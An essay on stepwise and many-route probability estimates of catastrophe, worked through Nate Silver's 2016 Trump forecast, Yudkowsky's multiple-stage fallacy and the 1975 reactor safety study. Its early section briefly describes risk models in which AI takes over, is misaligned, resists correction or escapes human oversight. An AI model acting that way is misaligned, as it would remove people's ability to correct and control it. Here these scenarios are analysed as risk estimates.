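# Past forecasts that tested stepwise and many-route reasoning about catastrophe

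## What does it mean to estimate by steps or by routes?

The catastrophes that worry people most have happened rarely or never, so forecasters seldom have enough past cases to calculate a probability from. Instead, they usually break the event into parts and judge each part. A stepwise, or conjunctive, estimate lists steps that must all happen for the event to occur, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. A many-route, or disjunctive, forecast lists several ways the event could happen and concludes that one of them will probably cause it. The forecast that gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination used steps, while Cold War forecasts of nuclear war relied more on routes. Both methods now appear in arguments over whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control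 over its future. The choice of method can affect the answer, because a long list of steps tends to lower an estimate and a long list of routes tends to raise it.

Engineers have used the two together for decades. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) draw the failure of a system as a tree. An AND-gate joins faults that must all occur, and an OR-gate joins faults that are each enough on their own. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the resulting limits on probability. A disaster that needs several conditions can be no more probable than the least probable of them, and one that needs only one of several is at least as probable as the most probable.

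### Multiplying the steps

P(B given A) stands for the conditional probability of B: the probability that B happens once A has. For three steps, the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If each of the three factors on the right is 50%, their product is 12.5%. Adding a fourth 50% step lowers it to 6.25%, and with ten such steps in total it is about one in a thousand.

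Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Only then may a forecaster drop the "given" and multiply the separate probabilities. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins are two-headed and half are two-tailed, and tosses it three times. Before the first toss, each toss taken alone has a 50% chance of heads. But if the first toss comes up heads, the coin must be two-headed, so the next two will come up heads as well. The chain rule therefore gives a 50% × 100% × 100%, or 50%, chance of three heads. Multiplying the three separate probabilities would give 12.5%, a quarter of the right answer. The tosses have a common cause, which is a single fact (here, which coin was drawn) that makes several steps succeed or fail together.

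Vesely and colleagues also warn engineers that when one fault makes another more likely, the chance of both can be much greater than the product of their separate chances. If one fault always causes the other, the chance of both equals the chance of the first. Suppose two backup pumps each fail one time in a hundred, and only because the power supply they share has failed. They fail together one time in a hundred, but multiplying their separate chances would give one in ten thousand.

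Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities can also give too high an estimate if one step makes the next less likely. If three steps each have a 50% chance on their own, the chance that all three happen could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and the separate probabilities alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

### Adding up the routes

Suppose there are three routes to an outcome, each with a 10% chance. If no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is the sum, 30%. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 90% × 90% × 90%, or 72.9%, which leaves 27.1% for at least one. If a common cause makes all three happen together or not at all, the chance is only 10%. For example, a town might lose its water because a pipe breaks, a pump fails or a reservoir cracks. If only a severe earthquake would cause any of these, and it would cause all three, the town's risk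 of losing its water is the risk of a severe earthquake.

A single formula covers all three cases. It is one minus the probability that every route fails, with the chain rule applied to the failures:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A) × P(not C given neither A nor B)

If the routes share a common cause, the failure of one guarantees the failure of the rest, so the product is 90% × 100% × 100%, or 90%. If the routes exclude one another, each failure makes the remaining routes slightly more likely, and the product falls to 70%.

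A forecaster who overlooks a common cause, and so assumes independence, gets too low a probability from a list of steps and too high a probability from a list of routes.

For rare events, adding the probabilities of separate routes gives nearly the right answer. Two independent faults at 1% each have a 1.99% chance of producing at least one failure, and their sum is 2%. Vesely and colleagues accept the sum as a conservative shortcut because it can overstate the probability of failure but never understate it. That bias is sensible when designing a reactor, but less so when trying to estimate the probability accurately. The shortcut fails with larger probabilities. Three independent routes at 40% each sum to 120%, while the true chance that at least one occurs is 78.4%.

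Each year can also be treated as a route to catastrophe. A 1% risk every year, independent of the other years, comes to about 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty. So a forecaster who calls the yearly risk small may hold the same view as one who calls the lifetime risk large.

Most real estimates mix the two rules. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) traces two paths to human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

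p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that AI then takes over, p₃ that this AI is misaligned, and p₄ that, if aligned, it is not corrigible (open to correction by people). Every step in a path must happen, so the probabilities within each path multiply. The two products add because the paths are mutually exclusive, as the same AI cannot be both misaligned and aligned. As an illustration, setting each probability to 50% gives 12.5% + 6.25% = 18.75%.

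The same risk can be estimated by steps or by routes. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity as the chance that four layers of protection all fail. This equals one minus the chance that at least one layer holds.

### Where a wrong answer comes from

Both rules are exact, so when a forecast built on them goes wrong, the error comes from the forecaster's numbers, list of steps or routes, or assumption of independence.

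Errors in the individual probabilities compound when a forecast multiplies them. Cappelen and colleagues consider four layers: a technical plateau (AI never becomes powerful enough), a cultural plateau (humanity bans the research), alignment (powerful AI has goals that leave people alone) and oversight (people can detect and disable AI that would not leave them alone). They estimate the probability that each layer holds, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, the probability that humanity is destroyed is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. Forecasters who choose 10% and 90% differ ninefold on the chance that any one layer fails, but 6,561-fold on the result. Smaller disagreements also grow. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, while a forecaster who lowers each to 80%, perhaps just from reluctance to sound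 too sure, gets 11%.

TFD, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. Someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes and adds them up can make almost any outcome look likely. TFD adds that people rarely write out the sum. They say that the case for some outcome "is disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit, which makes it harder to catch than an overlong multiplication whose factors are written out.

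The list of steps can also be wrong. If one of the steps is not necessary, the product is the probability of only one path to the event, and the event itself is more likely. If the forecaster has left out a necessary step, the product is too high. A list of routes can have corresponding faults, and a missing route makes the total too low. For safety work, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that blocking an essential link reduces the risk from that pathway, but that a claim about the overall risk requires examining the alternative routes and the vulnerabilities they share.

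The philosopher Leonard Dung, replying to Cappelen and colleagues, proposes using two kinds of estimate of the probability of catastrophe together. An estimate that multiplies the probabilities that each known way to survive will fail is too high if it overlooks a way to survive. An estimate built from known ways to be destroyed is too low if it overlooks one of those. Dung therefore treats the first as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper, at least one of the estimates must be flawed. He also explains that adding a catch-all entry for "everything else" does not solve the problem of missing items, since nobody can put a sensible probability on scenarios that nobody has concretely thought of. The proposal seems right, but the bounds hold only if the probabilities of the items on each list are sound. If a forecaster overrates a story of destruction,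 the "lower bound" can be well above the true probability.

### What one outcome can show

Events with a 2% probability happen about one time in fifty. When one does, the outcome alone does not show whether the forecaster who said 2% was wrong or was right and unlucky.

The outcome can still help compare two forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 2% chance, another gave it 20%, and it happened. The outcome was ten times as probable under the second forecast. This number, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have favoured the first forecast, but only by 98% to 80%, or about 1.2 to 1. It would take around eleven such non-events to offset one occurrence of the event.

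How much someone should change their mind after the event depends on what they believed before it. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Someone who began by thinking the 2% forecaster four times as likely as the rival to have the right number would favour the rival by five to two after the event. That is a large shift, but the 2% figure would still have a better than one in four chance of being correct.

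A likelihood ratio always compares a hypothesis with a rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* adds that evidence can count against two hypotheses and still favour one over the other. If one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 5%, and it happens, the outcome favours the second by 2.5 to 1, though both do worse than anyone who says 50%. Saying that a forecast failed is therefore incomplete without naming an alternative that did better.

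To tell whether a forecaster was wrong or just unlucky, we need either a longer record or a look at the reasoning. A short record can be enough when the errors are large. If a forecaster gave each of ten independent events a 2% chance and three of them happened, that outcome would be roughly 240 times as likely under a rival's forecast of 20% for each. Smaller errors take far longer to detect. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster is ahead with probability 37.5%, behind with probability 12.5%, and otherwise level. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having the better record. The paper also tests calibration, which means that events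 given an 89% chance happen about 89% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster at 89% needs 2,588 years to reliably outperform one who is nearly as good, at 85%.

Having fifty states vote on the same day speeds this up very little, because a polling error in one state tends to appear in the others. By the formula that Grimmer and colleagues give, if correct calls in any two states have a correlation of 0.5, fifty states provide about as much information as two independent contests. When outcomes share a cause, a forecaster's track record can therefore contain less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

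Judging a forecast by its reasoning also has limits. Grimmer and colleagues allow that criteria other than accuracy can weed out implausible methods, but they doubt that theoretical argument can choose between plausible ones. With a stepwise estimate, a critic can at least check whether each factor was conditional on the ones before it and whether every step was necessary. Even this is risky in hindsight, because a critic who knows the outcome will find a neglected route more easily than one who does not.

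### What makes a forecast scorable

These comparisons require an event defined clearly enough that people who disagree about the forecast could still agree on whether it came true. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast gives dates but describes the event too vaguely to judge. Depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people, the growth of the internet would make it come true in quite different decades.

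A forecast also needs a date. A warning that nuclear war is bound to come someday could come true, but no period of peace could prove it wrong, because the war might still start later. With a deadline, the forecast can be proved wrong, and the yearly arithmetic above shows why the length of the period matters as much as the percentage.

A dated forecast without a probability can still be right or wrong, but nobody can work out a likelihood ratio from "likely" or "a serious danger" without first guessing a number. The score then depends heavily on that guess. If the event doesn't happen, a reader who took "likely" to mean 60% will judge the forecast leniently, because that reading leaves a 40% chance of no event, while a reader who took it to mean 95% will consider the forecast nearly refuted.

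Many warnings also come with a condition, such as war within ten years unless the great powers disarm. If the powers disarm, the forecast no longer applies, so the peace that follows is no evidence against it. If they disarm only a little, the forecaster and critics can argue indefinitely over whether the condition was met, and the forecast is not much easier to score than one without a date.

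## Why was Trump given a 2 percent chance of the 2016 nomination?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver's website, FiveThirtyEight, had correctly predicted the winner of all fifty states in the 2012 presidential election (The Washington Times, 2016). He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplied the six chances to get 1.6 percent, which rounds to 2 percent. Eleven months later the Republican convention nominated Trump.

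### The six stages

The stages followed the election calendar. The right-hand column below shows Trump's chance of nomination after he passed each stage, for a forecaster who still gave him a 50% chance of passing each remaining one.

| Stage | What happened | Chance of nomination, with later stages still at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | Trump entered in June 2015 and soon led the polls, in a field that grew to 17 candidates | 3.1% |
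| Heightened scrutiny | He kept the lead through the autumn, apart from a spell when Ben Carson surged | 6.25% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | In February 2016 he came second in Iowa, with 24% to Ted Cruz's 28%, and won New Hampshire with 35% | 12.5% |
| Winnowing | He won South Carolina and Nevada, and by mid-March only Cruz and John Kasich still opposed him | 25% |
| Delegate accumulation | On 26 May he passed the 1,237 delegates that make a majority | 50% |
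| Endgame | The convention nominated him on 19 July | |

The fifth stage remained undecided for weeks. In mid-March Trump led with only about 36% of the votes cast so far, because his rivals had split the rest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trump just won big. He still faces contested convention* described how he might fall short of a majority of delegates. FiveThirtyEight's surveys of experts put his likely delegate total at 1,175 to 1,208, according to the National Constitution Center's *Will Pennsylvania's GOP primary trump the party's convention*. He then won New York and five other northeastern states in April and every delegate in Indiana on 3 May. Cruz withdrew that day and Kasich the next.

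### How the figure moved

Silver doubted Trump's chances before he calculated them. In July 2015, in a passage that Gizmodo Australia reprinted, he wrote that a candidate in a field of sixteen can lead with 15 or 20% of the vote even if every other voter detests him. He expected Trump's support to fade, or at least to stop growing while other candidates gained support as rivals dropped out. He also relied on a political science theory known by the title of the book *The Party Decides*. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, the theory is that parties choose candidates who can win and who share the party's positions, and Trump seemed to fail both tests.

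The 2% rose slowly. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* has Silver at "about 5 percent" in September 2015. In November he put the chance above zero but considerably below 20%, and in December he added a note to the six-stage article warning that Trump's hardest hurdles were still ahead. By early January 2016 he was at 12 or 13%, as Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports. (Accounts of the starting point differ a little. The Washington Times has him saying on television in May 2016 that he had begun at 5%.)

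Silver's January figure was about twice what the stages would have given. Nobody had voted yet, so Trump had passed at most two stages, and the chance of winning four more coin flips is 6.25%. Whatever Silver believed in August, by January he was not treating each remaining stage as a coin flip.

After Cruz withdrew, Silver conceded the error. Political Wire's *Wrong on Trump* (2016) quotes him as writing that a year earlier he would have thought anyone predicting Trump's nomination was "nuts". Two weeks later, in a passage reproduced in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, he said he now thought 2% or 5% was too low, but 10% or 15% was "entirely appropriate" for a forecaster who had built a model or thought harder.

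### Multiplying chances that ignore earlier successes

In March 2016, with four stages behind Trump and two ahead, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, used the forecast as an example in an argument about method. He compared Silver's numbers with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Silver's 50% for each remaining stage implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while the market odds were 74%.

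Yudkowsky accepted that a low figure in August 2015 might have been reasonable. He objected to the 50% for each of the last two stages, because those probabilities should have been conditional on Trump having already passed the first four. He suspected that Silver had instead pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Yudkowsky called the general pattern the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages, giving each a middling probability and multiplying.

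A made-up candidate shows how much the mistake can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the candidate is ordinary and passes any given stage 40% of the time, and a 10% chance that he is durable and passes any given stage 90% of the time. At the outset each stage, taken alone, has a 45% chance:

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45

Multiplying six of these gives 0.8%. But the candidate is one type or the other for the whole race, so the right calculation works out all six stages for each type and then combines them:

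0.9 × 0.4⁶ + 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 0.057

The true chance is 5.7%, about seven times the product of the separate figures, because all six results depend on the candidate's type. Each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is durable, which raises his chance of passing the next.

| Stage | Chance that he is durable, before the stage | Chance that he passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
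| 3 | 36% | 58% |
| 4 | 56% | 68% |
| 5 | 74% | 77% |
| 6 | 86% | 83% |

Multiplying the right-hand column gives 5.7% again, as the chain rule requires. Once a candidate has passed the first four stages, the chance of passing the last two is 64%, but a forecaster still using 45% for each would say 20%. Someone who said 5.7% at the start and 64% in the spring would have been right both times, so a steep rise in a forecast is not a sign that the early number was wrong.

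This fault explains only part of Silver's error. His first four stages had a joint chance of 6.25%. If he had put 74% on the last two together, instead of 25%, his total would have been 4.6%, which is three times his actual product but less than half of the 10% or more that he later called appropriate. If that later verdict is right, his estimates for the first four stages were also too low.

Even the 4.6% figure assumes that Silver should have used the market's estimate, which favors his critics in one respect. Bettors in March knew not only that Trump had passed four stages, but also who had dropped out and how far ahead he was. His chance would have been lower if he had got through with a smaller lead, and a forecaster in August had to average over all the ways he could get through. The market's estimate also changed. On 1 April the betting exchange Betfair had Trump at 56%, down from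 about 70% a week before, according to Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016). That is closer to 25%, though the gap is still wide.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder imagines a burglar who has a 90% chance of picking each of a safe's ten locks. His chance of opening the safe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. People reportedly guess much higher, which psychologists count as an error. Van Gelder suggests, as a conjecture to test, that these people may be imagining the locks opening one after another and raising their opinion of the burglar as they go. Someone who watched a real burglar open nine locks would likewise conclude that he was very good and would almost certainly open the tenth. If the conjecture holds, the untrained guess is wrong about the puzzle, which fixes the chance at 90%, but often sensible about real burglars, whose skill nobody knows in advance.

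### Imagining a surprise and living through one

Yudkowsky also argues that even people who try to condition on earlier successes adjust their estimates too little. In August, it was hard to imagine how much one's view of Trump would change by March if he kept succeeding, because the surprise hadn't happened yet.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton undergraduates about the states that Bill Clinton won and lost in the 1992 presidential election. One group of twenty watched the experimenter look up the result in one swing state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second. Another twenty only supposed the first result and answered the same question. A third group had no information about any other state. The third group's average estimate was 51%. The average was 53% among those who supposed the first result,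 a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 64% among those who learned it. In the election, 60% of the pairs of states went the same way, so the students who learned the result were close on average, while those who supposed it barely took it into account.

In two further experiments, the students drew cards from decks they had just seen, and the average estimates of the two groups matched. But students who had learned what was on one half of a card were more accurate about the other half than those who had only supposed it. In the first of these experiments, the first group's answers missed the true probability by 9 percentage points on average, and the second group's by 16.

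These experiments used small groups of students making one-step guesses, and nobody has shown that a professional forecaster shrinks his updates by the same amount. But Silver's task was harder because he had to look several steps ahead. If the market was right in March, Trump's chance of passing each of the last two stages was about 86% on average. To match that in advance, Silver would have had to imagine four unlikely successes and then raise his estimates for the last two stages from 50% to about 86%.

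### Other routes, middling numbers and extra stages

Yudkowsky's list also includes neglected alternatives, meaning that a stage may be unnecessary because there is another way round it. He thought this had played no critical part in Silver's case, and the result supports him, since Trump won a majority of delegates before the convention. But the April betting shows that the fifth stage, winning enough delegates, was not strictly required. If no candidate had a majority on the first ballot, most delegates would become free to switch, and Trump could still win on a later one. Betfair's bettors put the chance of several ballots at 63%, which left 37% for a first-ballot decision. They gave Trump a 56% chance overall, so even if he won every first-ballot decision, the other 19 points had to come from later ballots. That implies at least a 30% chance of winning if there were several ballots. Silver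 thought those prices made little sense. If the bettors were right, multiplying "wins enough delegates" by "wins the convention" would have missed a sizeable part of Trump's chances.

The remaining criticisms concern how people choose numbers. Most people are reluctant to give a stage 90%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Yet in March 2016, matching the market meant giving about 90% to the delegate stage and 80% to the convention stage, the two that remained. Yudkowsky observes that without a market to point to, anyone who wrote down those figures would have sounded reckless. Someone who won't go above the middle of the scale can bring any event's probability close to zero by listing more stages, and a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to do so.

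The 10 to 15% chance that Silver later defended requires about 68 to 73% at each of the six stages, whereas the 2% he published came from using 50%. Neither 50% nor roughly 70% would look odd to a reader considering one stage at a time. If Silver had split each stage in two and kept 50% for all twelve, his estimate would have fallen to about one in four thousand, though nothing about Trump would have changed.

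Giving every stage the same 50% chance looks more suspicious than the number of stages. Surviving a summer of scrutiny and winning a majority of delegates are very different tests, and only a forecaster with no particular view of either would give them the same chance. For a single question, 50% is often a modest answer when the forecaster doesn't know, but multiplying six such answers gives about 2%, which is a very confident forecast that Trump would lose.

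### Is it a fallacy at all?

Yudkowsky said that he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to use it. Taken literally, that advice goes too far, because the chain rule of probability is exact. An estimate isn't wrong merely because it multiplies stages. A critic has to show that the forecaster made a specific mistake, such as treating an optional stage as required or failing to imagine the world in which the earlier stages have happened.

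Jeff Kaufman made that complaint. Yudkowsky had called him an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" offender, far worse than Silver. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that his body could be frozen at death and later revived. He had listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. A footnote had explained, for example, that the figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business was the chance that it failed given that society had not collapsed. He saw no serious second route to revival, and gave physical revival without scanning the brain less than 0.1%. He also said he had not been looking for reasons to say no, because he had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have done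 so if his estimate had been high enough.

He conceded that his first version had several catch-all entries for unlisted failures, which together added up to a 75% chance that something else would go wrong, and he had since corrected this. He also agreed that it is very hard to picture a world in which several unlikely things have already gone well, and called this a real reason to take such predictions less seriously.

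A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post took up that last concession. By Kaufman's own figures, there was about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one possible explanation is that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make the later revival technology more likely. The same reasoning applies to the durable candidate, and a footnote reading "conditional on everything above" does not bring that explanation into the estimate. The reader added that conditioning around thirty events on one another looked daunting, and that Kaufman might still not be badly wrong.

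Other commenters objected to the name. One asked whether the fallacy was breaking an event into stages or making the errors Yudkowsky described, and thought the label let critics treat the first as if it were the second. Another worried more about people who trust flimsy models too much than about people who are too timid. Both problems can occur together here, because probabilities that are too moderate at each of six stages multiply to an extreme final probability. A forecaster can therefore be underconfident at every stage and overconfident in the result.

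Kaufman's best argument is that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages works elsewhere. Businesses use this method to estimate a conversion funnel: what share of the people who see an advertisement will visit the site, what share of visitors will open an account, and what share of those will buy. He says multiplying these shares does much better than guessing the final share directly. Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, so Kaufman asked for more, of both success and failure, before anyone called the approach a trap. One commenter recalled that top forecasters in a prediction tournament used stages all the time.

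The funnel is a good example, but it differs from Silver's case in where the numbers come from. A company can count how many of the people who opened an account went on to buy. That share is already conditional, because the count leaves out everyone who dropped out earlier. It also reflects the common cause, keenness, because the people who reach the last step are the keen ones. Silver needed the share of candidates like Trump who won enough delegates after getting through the winter, among all those who got through it, but there had been hardly any candidates like him to count.

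### A missing model or ignored polls?

In his own post-mortem, Silver mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model and said little about multiplication. Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016) quotes a passage in which he called the early percentages "educated guesses" and wrote that he and his staff had been acting like pundits who attach numbers to their opinions. They then changed their minds too slowly. With a model, they would have had to weigh the evidence by a fixed rule. They had not built one because the present nominating system goes back only to 1972 and the records are patchy.

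Silver also admitted that he had learned the wrong lesson from the 2012 nomination race. He had criticized experts for dismissing Herman Cain, a businessman who briefly led the polls, and told them they underestimated how wrong they could be. Cain dropped out a month later. According to Business Insider, Silver "over-learned" from that and became overconfident himself when Trump ran.

Sam Wang, who ran the rival Princeton Election Consortium, agreed that there had been no real model but blamed the error on analysts' resistance to evidence. In January 2016, before any votes, he argued in *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* (Wang 2016) that analysts had committed themselves to *The Party Decides* and so found it hard to accept the polls. A theory fitted to past elections is reliable only to the extent that the old pattern is likely to continue. After Trump had secured the nomination, Wang wrote in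 *Did data journalism lose* (Wang 2016) that FiveThirtyEight had retreated from the six stages too gradually. He called this motivated reasoning, meaning that people resist evidence for conclusions they dislike.

These explanations lead to different remedies. If Silver is right, a forecaster without a model should build one or widen the range of his guesses. If Wang is right, good evidence was available and the forecaster should have given it more weight, with or without a model.

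Wang's argument from the polls is weak against the 2% given in August 2015, and he half concedes this. He wrote that the early polls were not very predictive, and that in July Trump might have been just another short-lived favourite. A reader of his blog listed Howard Dean in 2003, and Rudy Giuliani and Hillary Clinton in 2007, as candidates who had large leads the year before the vote and still lost. By January 2016 the polls were a good argument against the 12 or 13% that Silver still gave Trump. Trump had led almost without a break for half a year, which no Republican had managed in the previous contest, and the party's rules for awarding delegates favoured whoever came first in a divided field. Wang's approach of using polls alone worked from then on.

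The estimate Silver later offered in place of the 2% also shows how little a model could have determined about Trump's chances. He compared Trump with six or eight similar earlier candidates, all of whom had lost. A standard rule for such cases starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success next time at 1/(*n* + 2). Six failures give 12.5% and eight give 10%, which matches the 10 to 12% in his post-mortem.

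But that answer depends mostly on the starting assumption. Another of Wang's readers noted that about sixteen people were running, so a forecaster might equally have started from an average chance of one in sixteen. If that starting chance counts for as much as one success in sixteen earlier tries, eight more failures lower it to 1/24, or 4.2%. The answer also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. A third reader doubted that Jesse Jackson, Gary Hart, Newt Gingrich and Herman Cain belonged in the same class as Trump. With so few cases, the estimate can be anywhere from 4% to 12% depending on the rule and the reference class, and the data can't show which to use.

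Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, was harsher about the revised figure. He thought it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to keep Silver's credibility, and he doubted that anyone would have seen it if Trump had lost. That doubt is fair, because a forecaster who revises his method only after a surprise will tend to correct his low estimates and leave his high ones alone.

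### Did the stages produce the number?

In the six-stage article, Silver explained the 2% as the result of giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage. If that is how he reached the number, estimating the stages first and then multiplying them, the forecast failed because of the method.

There are reasons to doubt that Silver got the 2% by examining the six hurdles. On 5 August he gave the same figure on a podcast, where Katherine Miller of BuzzFeed said 0% and his colleague Harry Enten said minus 10. They seem to have been picking numbers to mean "almost certainly not". It would also be strange to examine six different hurdles and find a 50% chance of clearing each, though convenient for someone who already had 2% in mind. Silver later described the early odds as educated guesses.

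In his forecast, Silver predicted that Trump's campaign "will fail by one means or another", a line Grindley quotes in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. This is a many-route argument, in which the campaign could end at any of six stages and so looks nearly certain to fail. The arithmetic is the same whether one starts from the chances of failing at each stage or the chances of surviving it. But it is easier to imagine six ways for a campaign to collapse than to judge how likely it is to survive each stage, and someone who starts from the ways of collapsing may never ask what they have in common.

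The most likely explanation is that Silver used the stages to illustrate a judgement he had already made, though nobody outside FiveThirtyEight can be sure. If so, the case is weaker evidence against multiplying stages than its fame suggests, because he would also have guessed 2% directly. It does show that breaking the forecast into steps did not protect against a mistaken judgement. A forecaster who picks the factors with an answer in mind will get that answer by multiplying them, which makes a guess look like a calculation.

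### What one nomination can show

Trump's nomination was six times as likely under a 12% forecast as under a 2% forecast. This is moderate evidence for the 12% forecast, enough to shift three-to-one odds in favor of the 2% forecast to two-to-one odds in favor of the 12% forecast.

Trump's nomination also supports higher forecasts over 12%. It favours a forecast of 50% over one of 12% by about four to one. The cartoonist Scott Adams had said 98%, apparently by subtracting Silver's number from 100, and the nomination favours his figure over Silver's 2% by 49 to 1. By this measure alone, the highest forecast was the best, however its author reached it. Silver's verdict that 10 to 15% would have been fair therefore has to rest on the earlier record of candidates like Trump.

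Nor do the six passes count as six further tests, since winning the nomination meant passing all six stages and a forecaster's probability for it already covers them. A check made along the way can add something. In March, before anyone knew who would win, Yudkowsky could compare the 25% that followed from the stages with the betting price. That comparison would have exposed the mistake of keeping each remaining stage at 50% after Trump had passed the earlier ones, even if he had lost at the convention. It depends on the bettors having judged well, and their price fell from about 70% to 56% in a week, so their judgement was far from settled. But every price reported that spring was more than double the 25%.

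## Where else did multiplied steps give far too low a number?

Silver's nomination forecast multiplied six numbers he had little data for. Engineers and financial analysts have multiplied probabilities with much more data and care, and some of their results still look far too low. The clearest cases are a government study of reactor accidents, the credit ratings of mortgage securities, and several models of the 2016 general election. NASA's estimate for the Space Shuttle was worse than any of them, but it probably didn't come from multiplying steps.

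### Reactor accidents

The first US power reactors had no record of serious accidents from which to calculate a risk. In 1957 a government study estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

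In 1972 the commission began a study meant to replace such guesses with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. For the fuel to melt, something must go wrong and then the cooling or shutdown system must usually fail too. Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. For each system, the team drew a fault tree to estimate the chance of failure from records of pumps, valves and human mistakes. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and combining the paths gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The team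 allowed for an error of a factor of five either way and thought it unlikely that it had overlooked any accident that would significantly change the risk.

On 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the core melted, but the containment building held.

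By the previous autumn the largest US commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time is 1.5%, and even 500 reactor-years would raise it only to 2.5%. The accident was about as surprising under Rasmussen's figure as Trump's nomination was under Silver's. It could have been bad luck, but reviewers had already found weaknesses in the calculation.

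### What the reviewers had found

The NRC had asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but poorly carried out. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure its error band was too narrow. Rasmussen's team had dealt inadequately with common causes, which lowered the figure. It had also used cautious regulatory assumptions and ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised it.

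Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction when they slide into the core. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000, so if rods fail independently, three neighbouring rods all fail one time in a trillion. Rasmussen's team also considered a common cause of failure, assuming a 1% chance that if one rod failed, all three would. That makes a triple failure one in a million. The team then took the geometric mean of the two figures, which is one in a billion.

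Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The independent figure was absurdly low, yet it made the answer a thousand times lower than the only realistic estimate available. An ordinary average would have given one in two million. In 659 reactor-years of US and foreign operation, the shutdown system as a whole had been found inoperable once, in a test at a German reactor. From that, the reviewers put the chance of the system failing when needed at about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

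In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out several systems that were supposed to back one another up. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low, but they repaired them in time. Rasmussen's team later estimated a 1 in 300 chance that such a fire would have led to a melt, partly by treating the timing of the last four valve failures as random. In fact, those four failed because the tank they shared ran out of air. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that nobody reading the study would have picked out fire as an important cause of accidents.

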